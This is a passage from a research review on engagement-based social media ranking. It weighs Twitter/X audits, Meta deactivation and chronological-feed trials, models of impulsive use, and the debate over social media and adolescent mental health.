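| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Authors' hostility to the out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
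| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' feeling towards their own side | +0.08 |
| Readers' feeling towards the out-group | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranked feed made readers feel more of every emotion the survey asked about, including happiness and anger. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, since Twitter tests its changes partly by whether users come back.

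Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the ranked feed's selection to the chronological one. Among political tweets, they slightly preferred the chronological selection, even though Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So the claim that engagement differs from what users want has decent support for political tweets, but this study gives it none for the feed as a whole.

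The researchers also used the ratings to build a third feed for each person from the ten tweets (out of about twenty) that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranked feed. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed.

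This drawback may be fixable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no more one-sided. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's software had picked half of those for engagement. A platform with millions of posts might therefore find civil opponents whom people are glad to read. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets they might normally have scrolled past.

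### Posts that clash with a user's values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values instead of their wishes for particular posts. In autumn 2024, 715 American X users rated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and let an extension record their feeds. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers then identified which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. They excluded posts by strangers, so those posts cannot explain the result.

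People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among those accounts' posts, X promoted values that correlated slightly negatively with the users' own (−0.15). It favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules over posts about caring for others. The negative correlation was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans (+0.04) but not for Democrats (−0.20). X's ranking may therefore work against Democrats' values and only slightly, if at all, against Republicans'.

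Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People of both parties mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they also used replies to argue with posts. The values in posts that Democrats replied to correlated slightly negatively with their own (−0.07). Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post about border security might then see more posts like it and argue with those too, and the software would count each reply as a sign that they want such posts.

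There is much less evidence for this loop than for the clash itself. The engagement data covered 961 actions by 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies, and the researchers have not tested the loop experimentally. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, lends the loop some support in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger, and that X had since changed it to favour friends' posts. Bier had reason to say that the problem was fixed, but less reason to blame X's own software for causing it.

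Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news story about the study, claims more than the data show. It reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, although the data on likes and reposts suggest the opposite. It also reports that the feed drifts further from what people care about as the software gets better at reading them. The slow-failure view predicts this drift, but the study did not compare better and worse versions of the software. Neither did Milli and colleagues, who also looked at a single period.

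A user's own replies can't fully explain what X promotes. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 X accounts for 24 days around the 2024 presidential election, each operated by a language model playing one of 14 personas. The agents could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on, but they could not reply. Across more than 200,000 post views, the ranked feed still showed them more toxic, polarizing and political material than the chronological feed did. It promoted right-leaning posts to both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. The software may have learned from other people's replies. Because the agents have no wishes of their own, the audit is evidence about what X supplies but doesn't measure whether anyone wants it.

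In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ranking by values directly. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, they reordered participants' own X feeds according to values expressed through a questionnaire or a set of sliders. Participants then saw the new feed beside X's version, without labels, and had to say which was which. They were right 72.6% of the time when the new feed used one value and 61.5% when it used several, compared with 50% for guessing.

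The new order was almost unrelated to X's. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.06. On their website, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms "fundamentally do not reflect users' desired values". This conclusion is too strong, because sorting posts by length would probably also produce an order unrelated to X's. People can also recognize a feed without preferring it.

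### Why longer use can mean a better or a worse feed

A platform could mistake engagement for endorsement even if it were sincerely trying to please its users rather than acting out of greed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely have assumed that the guest wanted more.

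Their model splits a user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user carries on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self gets to choose only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place, with a realistic idea of how a visit is likely to go. The model has four quantities:

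- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- *W* is the value of spending that time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

At first the reflective self is enjoying the visit and gains *v* − *W* from each item. This lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then it has had enough, but it can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items. Each of these wastes time worth *W*. Adding the two stages together gives:

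items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose that *v* is 2 and *W* is 1 (the numbers are invented), and the platform tries two changes to its feed.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
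| Hooks the impulsive self | 0.90 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

Both changes double the length of a visit, so they look equally successful in an A/B test that measures engagement, even though one doubles the benefit to the user and the other eliminates it. If the platform made the third feed any more moreish, the reflective self would stop opening the app. The company would see engagement rise steadily until one of its heaviest users quit.

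Moreish items may also be better, which makes engagement even harder to interpret. Suppose that *v* rises steadily from 2 towards 3 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1, while *q* stays at 0.90. The user's benefit then grows until a visit lasts about 12 items, then shrinks, reaching zero at about 30. A company that relied on engagement would be right at first, but it couldn't tell from the length of visits alone when longer visits had started to reduce the user's benefit.

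The model is a simplification, and nobody has measured *p* and *q* for a real feed. But it does show that removing the profit motive wouldn't be enough, because a well-meaning platform would still need some evidence besides engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues think even a small amount of such evidence could help.

They also assume, without trying to prove it, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. In their model, a feed can at worst provide no benefit on average, because the reflective self can always stay away.

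### Self-control and the fear of missing out

Users do seem to have trouble stopping. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their own future screen time, and those people used social media substantially less. Because the users chose the limits themselves, this is better evidence than an outsider's opinion that people scroll too much. Temporarily paying people to use social media less also reduced their use after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming, a factor that Kleinberg and colleagues leave out of their model.

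Brookings' *Digital addiction* describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Allcott and colleagues applied an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That is a large share, but most use has other causes. The estimate covers all use of the platforms, so it doesn't show how much ranking contributes to the problem.

People with perfect self-control might still use something they wish did not exist. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. To discourage careless answers, they told the students that they might later make a real offer at a random price, but only to those whose answers implied they would accept it.

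TikTok users wanted $55 on average to quit alone, and Instagram users wanted $47. These averages fell to $39 and $37 if the researchers were also asking other participants on campus to quit. But if every participant at their university had to quit, TikTok users would pay an average of $24 to make it happen, and Instagram users would pay $6. Students who did not use the platforms would pay even more. Users who wished the platform gone but stayed on it most often gave fear of missing out as their main reason (76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok).

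This seriously weakens the argument that billions of people must value social media because they keep using it. The students had good reason to stay on the platforms while everyone else did, but many would have preferred that nobody used them. Kleinberg and colleagues' reflective self can't solve this problem by deleting the app, because life without Instagram is worse when all one's friends are on it.

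Students disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. About 60% of TikTok users, but only 46% of Instagram users, put a negative value on having the platform on campus. When the researchers asked directly whether they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, only 33% of its users said yes. The questions differ, since one is about four weeks on one campus and the other about the whole world, but the gap is a reason not to treat either number as what students really want. Students are also not typical of all users, and the trap does not depend on ranking, since a chronological Instagram could make people just as anxious about missing out.

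### The case for trusting what people do

In at least some settings, software trained on engagement is much better than chance at choosing things for people, which suggests that engagement is a useful guide to what they want, if an imperfect one. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) modelled the choices of two million Netflix users among about 7,000 films and shows. It estimated that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it recommended whatever was most popular, and by 4% if it returned to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier. Most of the gain from recommending a title came from matching it to the right people, and much less came from putting it on the screen.

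These estimates measure value to Netflix, which employed five of the six researchers and paid the sixth as a contractor. They use engagement as the measure of success, which is the measure in dispute, and the researchers decline to make precise claims about the value to users. Netflix is also a favourable case, because customers can cancel their paid subscriptions and cannot argue with one another on a film's page.

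Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, trained one system to predict which news article a person would actually want to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. In an experiment with 6,488 people, both systems did better than a random choice of article on every measure, including whether people felt better off. So personalization based on what people actually want has some value even by the standards of its critics.

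The two systems often recommended different articles. For example, the system based on people's ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the other was more likely to suggest a paternity scandal. When the recommendations differed, 52% of people chose to read the article that matched their actual preference and 40% chose the one that matched their ideal. They also enjoyed the ideal article less, but they felt more strongly that it had left them better off and that their time was well spent, and they would pay about 19% more for the service.

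Khambatta and colleagues consider this result encouraging for platforms willing to base recommendations on people's ideals. But people may feel that they ought to call an article on personal finance worthwhile, regardless of what they got out of it. Participants said they were more likely to use the service again, but the experiment recommended only one article to each person. If fewer people click on and enjoy a service's suggestions, it might lose them within a month.

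Economists have long doubted surveys because people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to avoid this problem by asking 20 young adults to build a news feed for an imaginary person instead of themselves. The participants had said they wanted high-quality news but had engaged with posts from unreliable sources. For the imaginary reader, they chose more reliable sources and prioritized accuracy and diversity. These choices may reflect their considered values, or they may only show that it is easier to choose good news sources for someone else than to stick to them oneself. The study included only people whose engagement didn't match their stated preferences, so it can't show how common that mismatch is.

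### Why neither preference settles what is good for someone

Even a platform that knew exactly what each user would click on and say in a survey wouldn't know which feed was good for them. Behaviour depends on what the platform has shown people, how tired they are, and whether their friends use it too. People also often have reasons to choose something they would be better off without.

Survey answers have a different weakness. When people say what they want from a feed, they may mean what they would enjoy, what would benefit them, or what they think is right, and these can differ. A news addict might sincerely believe they have a duty to follow every development in a distant war, and sleep badly as a result. Someone else might feel guilty about an hour of celebrity gossip that was a harmless way to recover from a hard day. The reflective self is not obviously the better judge in either case,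 though Kleinberg and colleagues build their model on its preferences.

People can also reflect carefully and endorse something that is bad for others. Some participants in the Twitter audit may have thought hard and still wanted to read attacks on their political opponents. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed matched to people's values could turn into a "value echo chamber", which he called "a very scary and dark reality". But he suspects many people also care about meeting different views.

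A disagreement between clicks and survey answers is a reason to look more closely at a feed, but it is not by itself evidence of harm. To test for harm, researchers have to change or remove the feed and measure something else about people's lives, such as their mood, sleep or knowledge.

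## What experiments find when people leave a platform or its feed is changed

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a platform temporarily and compare them with users who continue. This removes everything the platform offers, including contact with friends. Other experiments keep people on the platform and change only how it orders posts. These ranking experiments provide more direct evidence about slow failure, because platforms optimize their proxy through ranking, though much of the public argument about social media relies on deactivation experiments.

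### Paying people to leave

The largest deactivation experiment took place before the 2020 US presidential election, in a partnership between outside academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block any result. The team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on that platform. A random 27% could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks. The others could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week, so that everyone experienced deactivating an account. The results therefore describe the effect of five extra weeks away.

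*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports how people felt, based on their combined answers to three questions about how often they had been happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results, including affective polarization, which is the gap between how favorably people view their own party and the other one.

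| Effect of deactivating | Facebook (SD) | Instagram (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional state | +0.060 | +0.041 |
| Affective polarization | −0.031 | −0.030 |
| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |

The Instagram result for emotional state and both polarization results did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance to account for testing many outcomes.

The emotional benefit was real but small. An improvement of 0.060 SD moves a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness training improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average. Some people may have gained more than the average suggests. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 SD when they left Instagram, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs confirming. (The trial included only adults, and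 the evidence on teenagers is a separate matter.)

Leaving also had drawbacks. People who deactivated Facebook got worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 SD, which is a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. For example, fewer of them knew that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. But they were less likely to believe certain false stories, such as one about millions of fraudulent ballots, though their overall improvement at spotting misinformation fell short of statistical significance. People seem to have been getting both news and rumours from Facebook. Political participation fell mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online, and turnout barely changed.

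Allcott and Gentzkow had run a smaller trial with other colleagues, and 1,637 participants, before the 2018 midterm elections. Leaving Facebook reduced participants' knowledge of the news about as much as it did in 2020 and improved their well-being somewhat more. But it also narrowed the gap between the two parties' supporters on issues by 0.10 SD, whereas the 2020 trial ruled out a change of more than 0.04 SD in either direction. Politics may have been so hard to avoid during a presidential election that leaving one platform made little difference, or the result may have depended on which issues the surveys asked about.

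In the 2020 trial, people who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on apps overall, and those who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps. Some of that time went to TikTok and YouTube, which also have ranked feeds. The trial therefore comes closer to comparing Facebook with its competitors than to comparing people who use feeds with people who don't.

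The participants were also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the trial, and the researchers enrolled only those who would leave the platform for $25 a week. The sample therefore excluded people who valued the platform much more than that or were too hooked to give it up at that price.

Payment does seem to be necessary. About 90% of participants used the platform on a typical day before the trial, but only 15–20% of the deactivation group did during it. Asking young adults to limit themselves to 30 minutes a day was far less effective, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being*. Of 346 people with a limit, only 10% kept to it for even one week. The group's well-being did not improve, but since so few of them cut down, this is hardly evidence that cutting down doesn't help.

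Most of the large trials have been American. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a plan for more than 8,000 people in 23 countries to reduce their social media use for two weeks, after pilots with 894 people in three countries. The researchers want to know whether the effects depend on a country's income, inequality and level of democracy.

### Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one

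The partnership with Meta also tested the effect of feed ranking. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months from late September 2020, while a control group kept the ranked feed.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, adds that the share of uncivil content on Facebook fell by almost half, while the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Yet the researchers found no significant change in polarization,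 political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Other trials in the partnership also found no measurable effect on polarization. One removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which reduced the political news they saw, including news from untrustworthy sources. Another cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, which gave people a less one-sided feed. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports the same result from removing political advertisements for six weeks.

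These results count strongly against the view that Facebook's ranking was driving Americans apart in 2020, but several things could explain them even if ranking does harm. Only about 6% of what people viewed on Facebook that year concerned politics, and it is hard to change anyone's mind during a presidential campaign. Three months may also be too short for an effect to appear. And people in the chronological group had friends who still used the ranked feed, so some of the posts they saw were ones that ranking had first shown to a friend.

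Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the trial to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. They therefore compared the chronological feed with a control group whose ranked feed, for part of the trial, limited misinformation more than usual.

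Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta data to estimate how much this mattered. From election day until early March, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower than usual. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so the emergency changes might explain much of that difference, but probably not all of it. Even if the ranked feed had contained 24% less untrustworthy content than usual for the whole trial, rather than just from election day, about six weeks in, an ordinary ranked feed would still have contained roughly 22% less than the chronological feed. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

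The objection is weaker for political attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues say only that some of the other results might also have differed if those outcomes were connected with exposure to untrustworthy sources. But the objection exposes a general weakness in this kind of research, because the company could change what Guess and colleagues were studying even though they had registered their plans in advance. According to Courthouse News, Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about the emergency changes. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

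### Switching ranking on

The Meta trials all took something away from people who had been using a ranked feed, often for years. If ranking had already had a lasting influence on them, turning it off for three months might not undo that influence. To test this, researchers need people who do not use the ranked feed and are willing to start.

X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so some were already using it without ranking. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it. X had no part in the study. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the trial could measure the effect of turning ranking on for them and of turning it off for the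 other 3,759.

The table gives the difference between people who switched and people who stayed where they were, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Put Republican policy priorities first | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
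| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

These effects of switching ranking on were all statistically significant, while none of the effects of switching it off were. The Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarization or party identification.

The difference between the two groups seems genuine, at least for policy priorities. A significant result in one group and an insignificant result in another can come from estimates that hardly differ. But the group that switched ranking off was three times as large, which makes its estimate more precise, and a fall of 4.7 points lies well outside its plausible range.

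Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranked feed was 20% more likely to show a conservative post and only 3% more likely to show a liberal one. It also showed 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations. Some people who switched ranking on started following conservative activists. The researchers looked at the chronological feeds these people would have had at the end of the trial and found 60% more posts by conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched. So even if these users turned ranking off again, they would still see much of what they had found through it.

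If the same thing happened on Facebook, the 2020 trial would have missed it, because people would still have seen posts from the friends, pages and groups they had added with the help of ranking, only in a different order. Gauthier and colleagues also suggest that this could explain why leaving a platform affects people's politics when switching off its ranking does not. The evidence that leaving has this effect is weak. Leaving Facebook reduced polarization in 2018, but in 2020 it had no clear effect on polarization, and its apparent effect on votes for Trump narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

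The asymmetry may also have other explanations. The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but no adjustment can rule out a difference in personality. Because the ranked feed is X's default, many of these people had probably used it before, so the trial does not measure the effect of first exposure to ranking. The evidence on feed content at the end of the trial comes from only 599 people.

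For the argument about slow failure, the effect's persistence matters more than its political direction. A company can change a ranking rule overnight, but people keep following the accounts they followed under the old rule. Correcting the software would therefore not be enough to correct its effects, which makes repair harder in roughly the way Christiano's later steps describe. Whether the ranking changed what these people wanted or only helped them find it is a separate question.

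It is less clear that optimizing engagement caused the effect. Posts in the ranked feed had about five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which fits that explanation. But Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects of ranking also depend on what a platform's owner prefers, and Elon Musk had bought Twitter the previous autumn. Earlier research found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, so Musk's preferences cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed in 2023.

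### Changing what the ranking rewards

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one is a crude test because it changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, people given a chronological feed saw less incivility but more misinformation. To test whether a particular kind of post does harm, researchers can keep the ranked feed and change only where those posts appear in it.

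Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds, without X's help. They published the trial in *Science* in 2025, and Gauthier and colleagues describe it. The reordering changed affective polarization, which neither Facebook's chronological feed nor X's own ranking had measurably changed. The result suggests that the order of a feed can affect how people regard their political opponents, and that a company could reduce the harm without giving up ranking.

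A browser extension can only rearrange what a platform sends. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) used Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply their own feeds, so that the researchers could control the whole process. During an eight-week experiment, they collected about 20 million posts and filtered out spam and hate speech. They then estimated which posts each participant was most likely to engage with and ordered those posts by a rule that depended on the participant's experimental group. Unlike the researchers in the Meta trials, they knew exactly what each group's ranking did and when it changed.

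The Bluesky researchers looked for a mistake like the one Lee and colleagues found in people's guesses about Reddit. Each week, they asked participants what percentage of posts on Bluesky were toxic and political, how acceptable other users would find such posts, and how much each party's supporters disliked the other side. A feed could distort these impressions without changing anyone's own opinions, and most earlier trials would not have detected this.

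The design required participants to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. The researchers could ask whether people enjoyed their feed, but they could not observe whether people would have kept using it by choice. A company would want to know that first when deciding whether to adopt a better feed.

### The platform and its ranking

When someone feels better after leaving Facebook, ranking may have little to do with it. They also no longer get notifications, argue with relatives or compare themselves with acquaintances whose lives seem better, all of which would happen on a strictly chronological Facebook too.

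Facebook's early history suggests that a platform can do harm without ranking posts. The site had no news feed when it spread from college to college in 2004 and 2005. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this staggered rollout to estimate that access to Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. Allcott and colleagues cite this estimate, which is larger than their own, and warn that the site has changed a great deal since.

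Misinformation also spreads without ranking. *Deactivation Experiment* studied WhatsApp, where rumours spread through private messages and groups, during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. People who went without multimedia content on WhatsApp in the weeks before the vote remembered seeing fewer of the false rumours then in circulation. Their beliefs did not become significantly more accurate, and neither polarization nor well-being changed significantly.

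There is little direct evidence that ranking makes users unhappy. Gauthier and colleagues asked people on X about their well-being and found no significant effect from switching ranking on or off. Their estimate for people who switched it off rules out a benefit as large as the 0.060 SD that people gained by leaving Facebook, but their estimate for people who switched it on does not rule out a harm of that size. This comparison is rough because the platforms differ and so do the trials' questions.

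Ranking could still harm people indirectly by keeping them on a platform longer, but this effect would be hard to detect. Suppose ranking accounts for a quarter of the time people spend on Facebook (an invented figure) and the emotional harm is proportional to time. Switching to a chronological feed would then improve people's emotional state by about 0.015 SD. Even the 2020 deactivation trial, with almost 18,000 Facebook users in its final survey, could measure such effects only to within about 0.03 SD.

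The evidence that people feel better comes from trials that took away a whole platform, while the evidence about ranking concerns what people see, how long they stay, whom they follow and, on X, what they think about politics. The deactivation trials don't isolate the effect of ranking, so critics who cite them as proof that engagement-based ranking makes people miserable are going beyond the evidence.

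### What trials of individuals cannot measure

All of these trials changed the feeds of a few thousand people while almost everyone else around them carried on as before. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that this makes them a poor test of the effects of mass adoption. Felton writes about American teenagers, but the reasoning applies to adults too.

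Suppose that *W*(1, 1) is a person's well-being when both they and everyone around them use a platform. *W*(0, 1) is their well-being if they alone leave, and *W*(0, 0) is their well-being if everyone leaves. A deactivation experiment estimates the benefit of leaving alone:

*W*(0, 1) − *W*(1, 1)

The benefit of a world without the platform is:

*W*(0, 0) − *W*(1, 1)

These differ by *W*(0, 0) − *W*(0, 1), which is what someone who has already left would gain if everyone else left too. No trial that treats people one at a time can measure this difference. In an invented example, well-being is 50 when everyone uses the platform, 51 for someone who leaves alone and 55 when nobody uses it. The trial would measure a benefit of 1, but the full benefit is 5. If the last figure were 48 instead, perhaps because the platform helps neighbours organise events that non-users enjoy, the trial would still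 measure a benefit of 1, even though abolishing the platform would make people worse off.

Felton lists several ways a platform can affect people who don't use it. Friends may pass on what they saw there, low mood can spread from person to person, and someone who leaves alone may miss out on what their friends arrange online. Institutions also adapt to a platform that everyone uses. The students who told Bursztyn and colleagues that they would pay to have their whole university quit TikTok evidently believed that some of these effects were large.

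Another limitation is that the deactivation periods in the trials Allcott and colleagues compared lasted five weeks at most. Nobody has good experimental evidence on whether the benefits of leaving would grow over several years as people find other things to do, or fade once the novelty wears off.

Leaving a platform also may not reverse the effects of joining it. Felton imagines Alice, who has used social media heavily for two years and learned to compare herself with everyone she sees there. Three weeks away may do little to change this habit, while someone who has just joined might pick it up in the same time. A trial of quitting would then understate the harm of joining. The 2020 trials may have understated the effect of ranking in a similar way, if the new follows people make under ranking persist after it is removed.

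The individual trials still estimate what someone needs to know when deciding whether to delete Instagram while their friends stay on it. For a government considering a restriction on everyone, Felton recommends trials that assign whole groups, so that the people around each participant also change their behaviour. Medical researchers face a similar problem with vaccines, because one person's risk of infection depends on how many others are vaccinated.

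Even a trial of whole groups would miss nationwide changes, such as publishers and political parties turning to outrage after Facebook's 2018 ranking change. If an experimenter gave a town a chronological feed for a year, its residents would still read articles and hear speeches written with the ranked feed in mind.

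## Whether social media caused the decline in adolescent mental health

The best-known nationwide harm people attribute to social media is the decline in adolescents' mental health since about 2012. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) cites an American survey in which the number of 18- to 23-year-olds reporting a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Suicide also became more common among young people.

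The decline extends well beyond the United States but is uneven. Between 2015 and 2018, the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data from PISA, an international school survey. The World Happiness Report (2026) ranks 136 countries by how the happiness of people under 25 has changed, and the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all rank between 122nd and 133rd.

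Some of the recorded increase in mental illness may come from changes in diagnosis and reporting. Doctors who screen more patients find more depression, and teenagers who feel less ashamed of it are more likely to report it on a questionnaire. How much of the increase these changes explain is uncertain. They can't easily explain a rise in suicides, though, and answers to questions about life satisfaction don't depend on a diagnosis.

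### Haidt's case

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, blamed smartphones and social media for the decline in adolescent mental health in a bestselling book, *The Anxious Generation* (2024). *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), the current version of the argument, separates the question of whether social media is safe for teenagers now from the question of whether its spread in the early 2010s was a substantial cause of the decline that followed. Haidt and Rausch are more confident about the present danger. They think this danger makes the historical claim much more plausible, but they accept that it does not prove the claim.

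Teenagers in most Western countries moved much of their social lives onto smartphones in the early 2010s, and depression, anxiety and self-harm began to rise soon afterwards. This timing is the starting point for the claim that social media caused the decline, but it is weak evidence on its own because much else changed in those years.

The risk also rises with use, especially for girls. In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one hour. Among girls, the heavy users were 2.65 times as likely. About a quarter of the girls used it that much, compared with a tenth of the boys. Other research found that social media use was most strongly linked to poor mental health around puberty, at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Haidt and Rausch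 therefore suspect that short experiments on college students greatly understate what years of heavy use do to a younger child.

They also expect larger effects on groups than on individuals. When most teenagers began socializing online, they spent less time together in person, so even those without accounts had less company. Someone who quits alone may end up lonelier, a trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among college students.

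Finally, Haidt and Rausch argue that an effect that looks small in standard deviations (SD) can still be large for a population. In the experiments they rely on, cutting down on social media improved well-being by an average of 0.22 SD. On a common questionnaire with a mean of 51 and an SD of 7, a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 7.7% of people score that low. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 SD, or about 1.5 points, the share would fall to about 5.0%, a drop of roughly a third. The arithmetic is right but assumes that everyone benefits equally, that the benefit lasts, and that results from young adults apply to teenagers.

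Haidt and Rausch base part of their case on harms to individual adolescents rather than on averages. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving an unwanted sexual advance on the platform in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents suffer harms of this kind every year.

### Small correlations and reverse causation

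Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, is Haidt's most prominent critic. In *The great rewiring* (Odgers, 2024), her review of *The Anxious Generation* for *Nature*, she wrote that the book's account of an epidemic caused by technology "is not supported by science". She thinks that teenagers who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently, which would produce the same correlation even if the platforms did no harm. She also fears that blaming social media will distract people from the real causes.

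Haidt and Rausch reply with studies that follow the same adolescents over time. Among 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy social media use predicted later symptoms of depression and anxiety. In another large American dataset, increases in use predicted later depression, while earlier depression and anxiety did not predict later use. Some studies find effects in both directions. This evidence makes it unlikely that reverse causation explains the whole correlation, but it does not establish that social media is the cause. A falling-out with friends, for instance, could lead a teenager first to spend more time online and later to become depressed.

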